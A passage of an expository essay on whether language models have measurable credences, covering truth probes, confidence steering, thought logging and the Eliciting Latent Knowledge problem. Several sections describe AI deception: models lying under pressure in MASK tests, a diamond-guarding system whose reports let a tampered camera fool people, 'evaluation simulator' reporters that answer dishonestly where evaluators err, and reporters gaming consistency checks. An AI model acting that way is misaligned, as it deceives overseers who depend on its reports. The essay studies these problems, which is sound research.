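In nearly every game, the reported answer changed at least once. Claude changed its number more often than if it had picked one at random each time, which would produce a change on 90% of turns. The researchers turned off random sampling, so the changes must have come mainly from the questions and answers added to the text. According to the model that judged the games, GPT-4o never contradicted itself in its yes-or-no answers. If it reported a polar bear on one turn and a panda on the next, both fitted everything it had said.

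Luo and colleagues conclude that models lack stable internal beliefs. A narrower explanation is that the models never chose a target during the game. The game didn't require them to write one down, and the question in the copied conversation may have prompted them to pick one that fitted the answers so far. The target changed unless the text stated it. A model that reasons first can write its target in its reasoning, but this helps on later turns only if the reasoning stays in the text. Reasoning didn't solve the problem in these games, and in some cases the target changed more often with it.

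Training can store a fact about Fincher in a model's weights, but neither the weights nor the text contained the secret number. The drift therefore doesn't show that a model's credence in such a fact would change from turn to turn. But the study does show that a question can produce a definite answer when the model had no settled state for the answer to reflect. The same could happen when a user asks for a credence in something the model hasn't yet evaluated.

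Making the report more stable doesn't solve this problem. Luo and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep its probabilities for the ten numbers close to those it gave at the start. The rate at which its reported choice changed fell from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself about that choice in every game.

### When to average

Whether averaging removes noise depends on which credence a researcher wants. In the example of the patient, suppose the target is the model's overall tendency, 25%. With *n* passages and *m* answers after each, the typical error of the average is

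$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}}$$

The table shows three ways to spend 25 answers.

| Passages | Answers after each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 5 | 2.4 points |
| 25 | 1 | 1.4 points |

Repeating the question after a single passage barely helps, because the passage biases every answer in the same direction. The average of the 25 answers would be close to the average of another 25 given after the same passage, which could make the measurement look much more reliable than it is.

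The advice reverses if the target is the credence behind one particular assertion. Suppose the model wrote a reassuring passage and then told the user that the patient was probably healthy. If its reports are accurate on average, its credence at that point was 20%. Twenty-five answers from branches after that passage would estimate this credence to within about 1 point. Averaging over all possible passages would give 25%, and collecting more answers wouldn't remove the difference.

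Researchers can test whether variation between passages is noise or a real difference in credence by checking whether the model's decisions vary with its reports. If it reports 20% after one passage and declines to screen the patient at a threshold of 25%, but reports 30% after another and screens, averaging the two reports would hide a difference that affects its decisions. If only the reports vary, they are more likely to be noisy readings of the same credence. Researchers can usually average over different wordings or orders of the same evidence, but they should not average across conversations with different evidence or across characters with opposing views.

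For a test of lying, the relevant credence is the one the model has in the conversation that contains the assertion. MASK takes neutral answers from other conversations. Researchers could instead copy the conversation just after the assertion and ask about the model's credence there, much as Luo and colleagues did with the secret choice. But the copy would include any role or pressure in the prompt, and a model that has just played a dishonest salesman may stay in character when asked.

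## Can a credence be found inside the network?

If a model stays in character when asked how confident it is, asking again won't help. Researchers with access to the network can instead examine the internal activity behind the answer. They can read and change any number in it, which nobody can do with a human brain. Herrmann and Levinstein recommend this approach because a model's behaviour is limited to text and it may have no preferences from which to infer its beliefs. Experiments on choices have improved since they wrote, but they still can't detect a model that acts on its own false reports. A measurement inside the network might, if researchers can work out which of the thousands of numbers amount to a credence.

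### How to train a probe

The usual tool is a probe. To build one, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" and "Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club*". They run each statement through the model and record the list of numbers, *h*, that one layer produces at the last token. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a figure between 0 and 1:

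$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A training algorithm adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until the figure is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The model doesn't change. Researchers then try the probe on new statements, giving it only the activity and not the words.

Suppose the probe returns 0.8 for the statement about Fincher. Training penalised the probe for its own errors, so the 0.8 is the probe's estimate, based on the network's activity, of how likely the statement is to be true. The network itself may not assign 0.8 to anything, even if the probe is well calibrated.

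Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained early probes of this kind in 2023. They used about 6,000 statements on six subjects, such as cities and animals, and tested each probe on a subject they had left out of its training. The probes classified most statements correctly, which suggested that they detected something that wasn't specific to the subjects they were trained on.

### Searching without an answer key

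In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. They paired each statement with its negation and trained a probe to give the two statements probabilities, $p^+$ and $p^-$, that fit together. For each pair, the probe's penalty, or loss, is

$$L = (1-p^+-p^-)^2 + \min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5.

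| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If a model's credence in a statement is 0.7, a probe that returns 0.7 for the statement and 0.3 for its negation has a much higher loss than one that returns 0.99 and 0.01. At best, then, this method shows which of the two statements the model accepts, but not how confident the model is. Burns and colleagues reported that their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly better than the models' own answers.

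In an earlier paper, Herrmann and Levinstein tested both methods on the LLaMA 30B model. They noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", the accuracy of the labelled method on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the training had included other negated sentences. Probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method achieved a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. Some had learned to detect the word "not". A probe that returns 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing the average difference between the two groups of sentences, but that wasn't enough in these tests.

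Many other properties satisfy the same formula. One example is being both true and widely believed. The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it always add up to 1. A probe that detected the property in the original statement and its absence in the negation could therefore have a loss close to zero without isolating truth.

Later work found that negation causes fewer errors in some layers of the network than in others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements misclassified nearly all negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well in the middle layers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained in 2023 with a classifier that uses only a statement's wording. After training on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller,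 the probes classified 97% of statements about Spanish translations correctly, compared with 49% for the wording classifier, so wording alone can't explain the probes' success. But when the training covered only "larger than" statements, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly, and the probe for a 70-billion-parameter model classified 55% correctly.

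### Four requirements for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein respond to these failures with four requirements for a state to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

They require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why a model does so well, and a state that was usually wrong about things the model plainly knows could not do that. But a probe can be accurate by detecting something else. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tests that combine easy questions about events before the end of a model's training data with questions about later events. There, a probe can predict which answers will be right by detecting that a question mentions 2025. Adding obscure questions about earlier events removes this shortcut, but others remain. Researchers can only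 use settled facts as labels, and those labels can't distinguish a probe that detects "true" from one that detects "true and easy to check online".

Coherence means that the state roughly obeys the laws of probability, stays the same when a sentence is reworded, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". If a probe gave very different scores to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", we couldn't say what the model believed about the cup. Coherence doesn't have to be perfect. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the beliefs it measured were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest adjustments to become so. But a state that tracked the events of a consistent novel could be just as coherent without being a belief.

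A probe has to work uniformly across subjects because people want to use it on questions whose answers they don't know, where they can't train a new one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes for Llama 3.3 70B that were trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the others, but failed to detect lies told to please the user. Training on all the types of truth and lying together produced a probe that worked on all of them, though it might still miss a new kind of lie. Uniformity isn't unique to belief either, because every sentence on every subject is more or less likely to occur in text. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track this likelihood instead of belief.

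Use requires the state to guide what the model does, as a belief would. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for staying dry. If researchers shift its internal activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the scale, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, that is evidence that it was using the state. Existing tests are usually narrower. Marks and Tegmark shifted activity along the supposed direction of truth and checked whether a model's answers to true-or-false questions changed. A state that tracked what the model's current role requires it to say could also pass that test. A stricter test is hard to design without knowing the model's aims, because a model could use the same accurate belief to inform or to deceive.

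A state could meet all four requirements and still not be the model's belief. For example, a state that tracks what a good encyclopedia would contain would be accurate, fairly coherent and applicable to every subject, and a model might well use it when answering. It would differ from the model's belief only where the model disagreed with the encyclopedia.

### How can accuracy help find a false belief?

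Suppose a model is convinced that Tarantino directed *Fight Club*. A perfect belief probe would return a number close to 1 for that statement. But the statement is labeled false, so training treats the correct reading as an error and rewards the probe for finding any activity that indicates the model is mistaken. Making a probe better at predicting the truth may therefore make it worse at reading false beliefs.

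Herrmann and Levinstein reply that accuracy is only a starting point. Someone trying to understand an unknown language starts with remarks on which the speaker is almost certainly right, such as those about the rain or the chairs in the room, and uses them to interpret stranger remarks later. Researchers can similarly train a probe where the model surely has true beliefs, then use it to find false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet.

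This answer works well for all-or-nothing beliefs. It works less well for credences, because the propositions that a model surely gets right are mostly ones it is nearly certain of. A probe trained only on these has no examples of what a credence of 0.6 looks like in the network. It will still return 0.6 for some statements, but that figure comes from the shape of the probe's formula.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the reply in *Believe It or Not*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents that presented falsehoods as fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They also trained probes on ordinary general knowledge. Except for the most absurd falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The model also used the false claims in related tasks and usually defended them when challenged. So a probe trained on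 truths can also find a model's false beliefs.

The probes gave much the same reading when the researchers merely put the falsehood in a persuasive prompt, but the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A high probe score can therefore reflect either a firmly held belief or a premise the model has accepted for one conversation.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by applying truth probes to a model's own answers. The probes' scores did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they predicted whether the model would later retract it. We would expect this if the probes had picked up the model's own judgement, even though they were trained to predict whether statements are true.

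### Information that a model carries but doesn't express

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes two common ways to decide what a state represents: by the information it carries, meaning what it correlates with, or by its use, meaning what it brings about in the rest of the system. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about its age, but the tree doesn't use that information. Probes establish only what information a state carries.

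Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that a probe could detect information inside a model that the model's answers didn't show. They gave a very small Qwen model 1,200 arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit. The model answered "YES" every time, but the probe gave valid conclusions higher scores than invalid ones in 96% of comparisons, even on forms of argument that were absent from the probe's training data.

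Most of this apparently hidden knowledge had reached the output probabilities. In 89% of comparisons, the model preferred "YES" over "NO" more strongly for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one, but it never answered "NO". When the researchers moved the cut-off between the two answers, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. In a larger model from the same family, the probe was hardly better than the output probabilities at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. Before concluding that a credence is hidden inside a model, researchers should check whether the output probabilities already rank the statements correctly.

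Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, studied errors that models pass over in silence. They built 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted wrong results in the earlier steps. For example, a step that should give 36 might give 37 or 360. Five versions of small Qwen and Llama models then continued from there, which gave these results:

| Signal | Error present or absent? | Will it spoil the final answer? |
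|---|---|---|
| Probe on internal activity | 0.985 to 0.994 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| Best signal from output probabilities | 0.57 to 0.69 | near chance or worse |

The figures show how often the signal ranked a pair of cases correctly, with 0.5 as chance. The probes also recognised types of error that the researchers had left out of training, with scores above 0.91. The models' wording gave almost no sign of error. Apart from the version that reasoned at length, no model hedged in any of its 258 solutions. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave a very high or very low one, and their answers were wrong about equally often in both cases.

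Goel and colleagues call this knowing without saying, but they claim only that a probe can decode the error. The network's activity may register an unexpected number, as it would an unexpected word in a poem, without the model having a low credence that the step is right. The probe also concerns an earlier step, whereas the confidence score concerns the model's answer, and the probe couldn't predict whether that answer would be wrong. When the researchers had the model redo the corrupted step, the probe flagged an error on 32% to 39% of the problems, down from almost all of them, but accuracy didn't rise to match. The state that the probe detected therefore probably didn't cause the wrong answers.

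### Changing confidence from the inside

Researchers have to alter a state to find out whether a model uses it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* does this with 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. The models first had to pick one of four answers, so the researchers could measure confidence, using both recalibrated output probabilities and stated confidence, before they mentioned abstaining. The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

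GPT-4o, now an old model, abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or subject. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. In all four models, stated confidence improved predictions of abstention even after the researchers accounted for output probabilities, although it was worse at predicting which answers were right.

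For the causal test, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which it barely did, and subtracted the average activity in the second group from that in the first. They then added a multiple of this difference, *v*, to the activity *r* in one layer while the model considered other questions:

$$\tilde{r} = r + \alpha v$$

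A positive $\alpha$ should raise the model's confidence and a negative one should lower it. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions when left unchanged, on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In that last case, the share of its attempts that were right fell from 59.2% to 53.7%.

This shows that the altered activity influences whether the model answers, but it is less clear that the activity represents confidence. The researchers chose the two groups by how strongly the model preferred answering to abstaining, so *v* could represent a willingness to answer. A person can become more willing to guess without becoming more confident. The study attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but it measures that shift by the output probabilities of the answers and of abstaining. Gemma always picked the most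 probable option, so those probabilities also determined whether it abstained, which makes the measure of confidence nearly the same as the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

A stronger test would build *v* from the questions without a fifth option and check whether adding *v* also raises the model's stated confidence and makes it accept bets on its answers. If adding *v* had all these effects, a common credence would explain them much better than a willingness to answer would.

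Other attempts to change behaviour through such signals have had mixed results. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that pushing a model's internal activity in a fixed direction failed to correct its medical errors, even though a probe could detect them. Erasing the same information lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests the model depended on it in some way.

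### The model's credence or the probe's forecast?

A probe can predict correctness better than a model's stated confidence does without measuring the model's credence. The invented model B from the beginning accurately reported a credence of 0.95 on obscure films but was right only half the time. Suppose its internal activity differs between obscure and well-known films. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers would then learn to return about 0.5 for the obscure ones. The probe would be perfectly calibrated, but its output for those films would be about 0.45 below the model's credence.

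Real probes may work in much the same way. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly from the model's activity on that question. They then tried to make the same prediction from a different model's activity on the same question, and overall this was about as useful. That makes sense if the probes mostly detect how hard a question is, because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. It would be very odd if the probes were detecting the first model's private confidence.

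On questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activity had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. So a model's activity does seem to contain some information about its memory that an outsider lacks, but this information accounts for only a small part of these probes' success.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions once the researchers accounted for difficulty, but could still help tell a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question. Even then, the visible text may contain the same clues as the internal activity. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write answers freely, ten features of the visible answer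 predict correctness at least as well as a probe does.

Their work also provides some evidence that a probe doesn't work out the answers itself. They asked a model where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On short routes, which the model could partly follow, the probe ranked the true answer above the false one in 70% of pairs. On long routes, where the network had worked out little, it did so in only 58%. But this shows only that the information came from the network, which can contain information about an answer that never affects the model's confidence in it.

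*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a probe that was far better calibrated than stated confidence on factual questions but didn't detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently. This is a failure if the probe is meant to forecast correctness, but an accurate measure of credence should make the same mistake whenever the model is sure of something false. On mathematical problems, the probe could still rank answers, but its probabilities were no longer well calibrated. Users therefore can't assume that a probability of 0.7 means the same degree of confidence for mathematical problems as for factual questions.

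Researchers who want to measure the credence could train probes to predict something other than correctness. The causal study trained probes to predict a model's confidence from its activity just before it answered. The probes accounted for 58% of the variation in recalibrated output probabilities and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. The same activity was a poor guide to which answers were right (0.59, where chance is 0.5). It seems to have contained much of the information behind the model's expressions of confidence, but little additional information about whether its answers were right. Such a probe will still learn any distortion in the measures used to train it, including one shared by the model's reports and output probabilities.

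### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system, which is more ambitious than a probe for single statements. It would keep a running record of a model's propositional attitudes, states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. In his example, a chess program's log records that the program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A fuller log would also give the reasons for each entry.

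No log could list all of a system's attitudes. A system that believes Fincher directed *Fight Club* arguably also believes that Fincher directed it or the moon is made of cheese, along with endless other "or" statements of this kind. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

Current probes fall well short of this. A good truth probe can score any sentence, but researchers have to supply the sentence. To build a log, they would need a way to discover which propositions the model is considering. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) took a step in this direction by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a probe for which of them belong together. They could read from a model's activity that Greg lives in Italy, but only within a small set of prepared categories. Sparse autoencoders break activity down into millions of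 features without researchers specifying them in advance. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. These features mostly correspond to concepts, and a list of active concepts isn't enough to identify a proposition. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

A log would also have to show whether the model believes a proposition, wants it to be true or merely supposes it for the sake of argument. Researchers can train a truth probe because they know which statements are true, but they have no comparable list of a model's goals. A model's written reasoning is already in sentences and sometimes includes goals and probabilities, but it can omit important steps or contain false reasons.

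The credence in each entry raises the same problem as any other probe output. If 80% of the moves that produce similar activity win, a probe could learn to assign the chess move 0.8, whatever the program's own confidence. To belong in the log, the figure must be the one the program uses to choose between this move and the alternatives, even if the move loses the game.

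## Can training guarantee that a model reports what it believes?

Developers can reward a model for correctly naming the director of *Fight Club* because they can check the film's credits. They can't reward correct answers to questions they can't check, and knowing what the model believes would be especially useful for those questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, with "latent" meaning hidden from the person who asks.

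"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each possible plan, and it carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video, the system has to take the picture into account, so in some sense it has the information that the diamond will be gone. People would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

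Developers could train a system to answer questions using simple cases in which they know what happened. But the system could get those cases right in two ways. A "direct translator" puts the system's own information into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give the same answers throughout training but different answers when a trick is good enough to fool people.

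### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is a model that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so developers can check an answer about rainfall. The reports don't mention sunshine. The model may be able to infer from the temperature whether the sun was shining, but the developers have no record to check its answer against.

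The formal version uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the variables include the model's answer and its reward. A variable is observable to someone who has direct access to its value and latent to everyone else. Sunshine is latent to the developers, so no arrow can run directly from sunshine to the reward.

A training strategy consists of a reward, a procedure for collecting data and an algorithm that turns an untrained agent into a trained one. An agent is "robustly capable" if it does as well as possible under every change in circumstances. For example, if such an agent learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero, it infers the wind from the other measurements instead.

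An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y \mid o) \ge \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Here *o* is what the agent observes and $\Pr_A$ is its own probability. An honest answer can be false. For example, suppose a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time. If the referee calls a player offside on the linesman's word, the referee is being honest even when the linesman is wrong.

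Like MASK, this definition leaves out how confident the agent is in its best guess. Solving the problem as Friedl and colleagues define it would therefore show which answer a model favours but little else about its credence.

They also prove that if an agent is capable enough, and its observations are enough to settle a question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers is then a sensible way to encourage honesty, provided the developers can recognise them.

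### Two reporters with the same rewards

Suppose evaluators judge a day sunny if it was warm and dry, and they reward the weather reporter whenever its answer matches their verdict. Their rule is right on every training day but fails on windy days, which the training data don't include. The model has learned from other sources that strong wind there usually brings cloud.

| Day | Model's best guess | Evaluators' verdict | Honest reporter | Evaluation simulator |
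|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: warm and dry | sunny | sunny | sunny | sunny |
| Training: cool and wet | cloudy | cloudy | cloudy | cloudy |
| Later: warm, dry and windy | cloudy | sunny | cloudy | sunny |

Both reporters earn the full reward on every training day. More data of the same kind wouldn't separate them, however much the developers collected.

The proof generalises this example. Let *D* be the agent's answer, *E* the evaluators' verdict and $y^*$ the answer that the evidence makes most probable. An agent could pursue either of two goals:

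$$U = 1 \text{ if } D = y^* \qquad\qquad \tilde{U} = 1 \text{ if } D = E$$

If the evaluators never make a mistake in training, *E* equals $y^*$ in every training situation, so any behaviour in training that is ideal for one goal is also ideal for the other. An agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ everywhere therefore looks perfect during training, and a strategy that cannot choose among perfect-looking agents may produce it. That agent will answer dishonestly in any situation outside the training data where the evaluators would be wrong.

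Predictable mistakes by evaluators during training make the problem worse. Suppose the developers add 100 warm, dry, windy days, 70 of them cloudy, and the evaluators call all 100 sunny. An honest reporter that can't tell these days apart says "cloudy" every time and gets no reward, while the simulator says "sunny" and gets all 100 rewards. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such cases every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes do less harm. If evaluators pressed the wrong button on one day in twenty, the honest answer would still be the most likely to earn the reward.

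The problem remains when the model is asked for probabilities. A model trained with the Brier score against the evaluators' verdicts scores best by reporting the probability that the evaluators will say "sunny". On the windy days that probability is 1, although the chance of sun is only 0.3. Friedl and colleagues add that a scoring rule gives someone with fixed goals a reason to be honest on a particular occasion, but developers need training to shape a model's goals so that it stays honest when nobody is scoring it.

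### What carries the proof

The theorem rules out only a guarantee of success. It applies to strategies that are "indifferent" between robustly capable agents, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, training might produce any of them. The hard part of the proof is showing that the simulator counts as fully capable in training. Once that is shown, it follows easily that training might produce the simulator. The proof gives no estimate of how often this would happen, and the theorem could still apply to a method that led to an honest model 99 times in 100.

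Other assumptions make the problem easier than it may be in practice. The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, every question clearly refers to one of them, and the agent is never wrong about what it observes. A real network might have no internal category for sunshine, and then it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. The result about predictable mistakes also assumes that an answer affects only the reward. That is reasonable for a report on yesterday's weather, but not for a forecast that a bank will fail, which could cause a run.

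Friedl and colleagues try to stay neutral about whether AI systems really have beliefs. They represent an agent's beliefs as its own causal model of the world. They rely on an earlier proof by two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent which adapts well enough to changed circumstances must have learned how its environment works. This supports attributing something like credences to an ideal agent. Current language models fall short of that ideal, so how far the argument applies to them is an empirical question.

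Someone who doubts that machines have beliefs can still accept the warning, because the proof does not assume that they do. Its two goals concern the best-supported answer and the evaluators' verdict. We attribute belief only when we call the first agent honest.

### Giving training more to work with

Developers can avoid the theorem's conclusion if they have grounds to prefer one well-behaved agent to another. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated reporters, since a human simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But an honest reporter could be even more complicated if the system's own model of the world is hard to translate into human terms. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes in the system's internal state. A bad reporter could earn that reward by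 using the internal state as a random number to choose among the stories that fit the video. These worst-case counterexamples show that a method can fail, but they don't show that it usually does.

Another approach is to change the training data. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second, honest persona to comment on a model's answers. According to the paper, if someone who saw only the answer could have written the training comments, the easiest thing for the persona to learn is to imitate that reviewer. The system that writes the training comments therefore also sees the hidden instructions that led to each answer.

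In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained models with prompts that describe the evaluator. In one experiment, a small Qwen model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. The reward for accepting a wrong answer depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt stated. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a description it hadn't seen in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without the descriptions. In three of the nine training runs, however, the method failed to overcome the model's habit of agreeing. A model trained this way also still predicts what an evaluator would accept, even if the evaluator is a better one. We know what an ideal evaluator would say about sums, but not about questions that no person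 can check.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that doesn't reward a model for approval. Most training text appears as a record of what someone said, such as "a newspaper wrote that the sun was shining". The model treats "the sun was shining" as a hidden fact that could explain the newspaper's words, and learns to assign it a probability. Developers could then ask about the fact itself rather than what people would say. The design is so far a set of requirements, not a working system, and it assumes that facts will generally explain the text better than rival explanations. Bengio and colleagues accept that it only partly solves the problem, because a network may contain information that it can't express in sentences.

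### Training reports and decisions to agree

A more modest aim is to train a model to act on the probabilities it reports. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) did this with six small Gemma and Qwen models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They turned records from 20 public datasets into 200 short descriptions, such as one of a student who might drop out. They first asked each model for a probability five times and took the average. Then, in a new conversation, they added a statement of how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be and asked for both a probability and a decision.

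Suppose a model puts a student's risk of dropping out at 6%. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the risk is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. If it later reports a risk of 30% and decides against support, it has changed its probability without new evidence and made a decision that contradicts the new probability. Training would teach it to report 6% and decide against support. The training answers came from each model's own earlier reports and the cost formula, not from whether the student dropped out.

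Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. Adding costs also shifted their reported probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond what random variation would explain. Training without reasoning reduced these shifts to between 0.02 and 0.12 and made contradictions less frequent for every model. After training on written calculations, the three strongest models gave decisions that contradicted their reported probabilities in fewer than 2% of cases on problems in a familiar form.

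The models applied the decision rule almost as well to new subjects as to old ones, but less well to new ways of presenting the costs. When the researchers left a whole type of presentation out of training, such as bets and trades, the models trained without reasoning still contradicted themselves 16% to 43% of the time. New presentations barely affected the stability of the models' probabilities, but new subjects made the shifts in probability two to three times as large. This suggests that the models had learned at least two separate habits rather than a general tendency to act on what they believe.

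### Training a model to update

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of models that two of them, Linlu Qiu and Tal Linzen, had helped train for earlier work on updating on evidence. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights to a user with fixed but unstated preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops, then learned which flight the user preferred.

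One copy of Gemma 2 9B learned from the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule, and another learned from the flights that users actually preferred. The program's recommendations were always reasonable given the evidence but sometimes wrong, and its fifth matched the user's preference only 81% of the time. The first copy agreed with the program in 84% of new cases and the second copy did so in 69%, compared with 33% for guessing.

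The researchers then trained probes to read each copy's representation of the user's preferences. The probes worked on both copies but were more accurate on the first. To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced part of the internal activity with a pattern typical of a different user, such as one who strongly prefers cheap flights. They scored whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, it should have. The first copy scored 0.77, and the second scored 0.52, close to chance. A random change of the same size had almost no effect on the first copy's answers.

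They also fed the probes' readings into the program's formula for choosing a flight. For the first copy, the resulting choices agreed with the program's 86% of the time, compared with 84% for the model's own recommendations. For the second copy, the figures were 78% and 69%, which suggests that it contained information about preferences that it didn't fully use.

This is better evidence of a working belief than behaviour alone, because the researchers changed the internal state and observed the effect on the choice. But they picked the layers and tokens that worked best for the first copy, and the second copy may use its information elsewhere. The study also covers only one highly structured task. The models only recommended flights, so the study doesn't show that a model trained this way would report its belief accurately if asked.

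### When a test becomes a lesson

Tests of whether reports fit decisions are informative because a model that merely produces plausible percentages has no obvious reason to pass them. Once developers train a model to pass, it has one. How much we learn from a pass depends on how much likelier it is if the reports reveal a credence than if they don't:

$$\frac{P(\text{credence} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{no credence} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{credence})}{P(\text{no credence})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{credence})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no credence})}$$

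Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model's reports reveal its credence, and a 50% chance that they come from habit. Before training, the model would pass a test 90% of the time if its reports reveal its credence and 15% of the time if they come from habit. A pass then makes it 86% likely that the reports reveal its credence. If training raises these pass rates to 95% and 90%, a pass makes it only 51% likely, barely more than the 50% we started with.

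Training can also erase evidence of a misreport. A model might have a credence of 0.3 that a student will drop out, report 60%, and decline to offer support when offering it unnecessarily would be as bad as failing to offer it when needed. That decision contradicts the report. The method of Yamin and colleagues would treat 60% as the model's belief and train it to offer support, which would remove the contradiction without correcting the report. They say their measures certify coherence, not accuracy. A similar problem could arise with MASK, which compares answers given with and without pressure. A model trained to repeat its neutral answer under pressure would get a high honesty score even if it believed that answer was false.

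In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising a reporter for inconsistency across cases, for example if it mentioned tampering with the camera only when people could have noticed it. They objected that a bad reporter could learn to play a "look consistent game", giving whatever answers would survive the checks. They thought such a strategy probably always exists but called their argument far from watertight, since keeping up a false story across many cases might take more computation than answering honestly.

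### Can training create the link?

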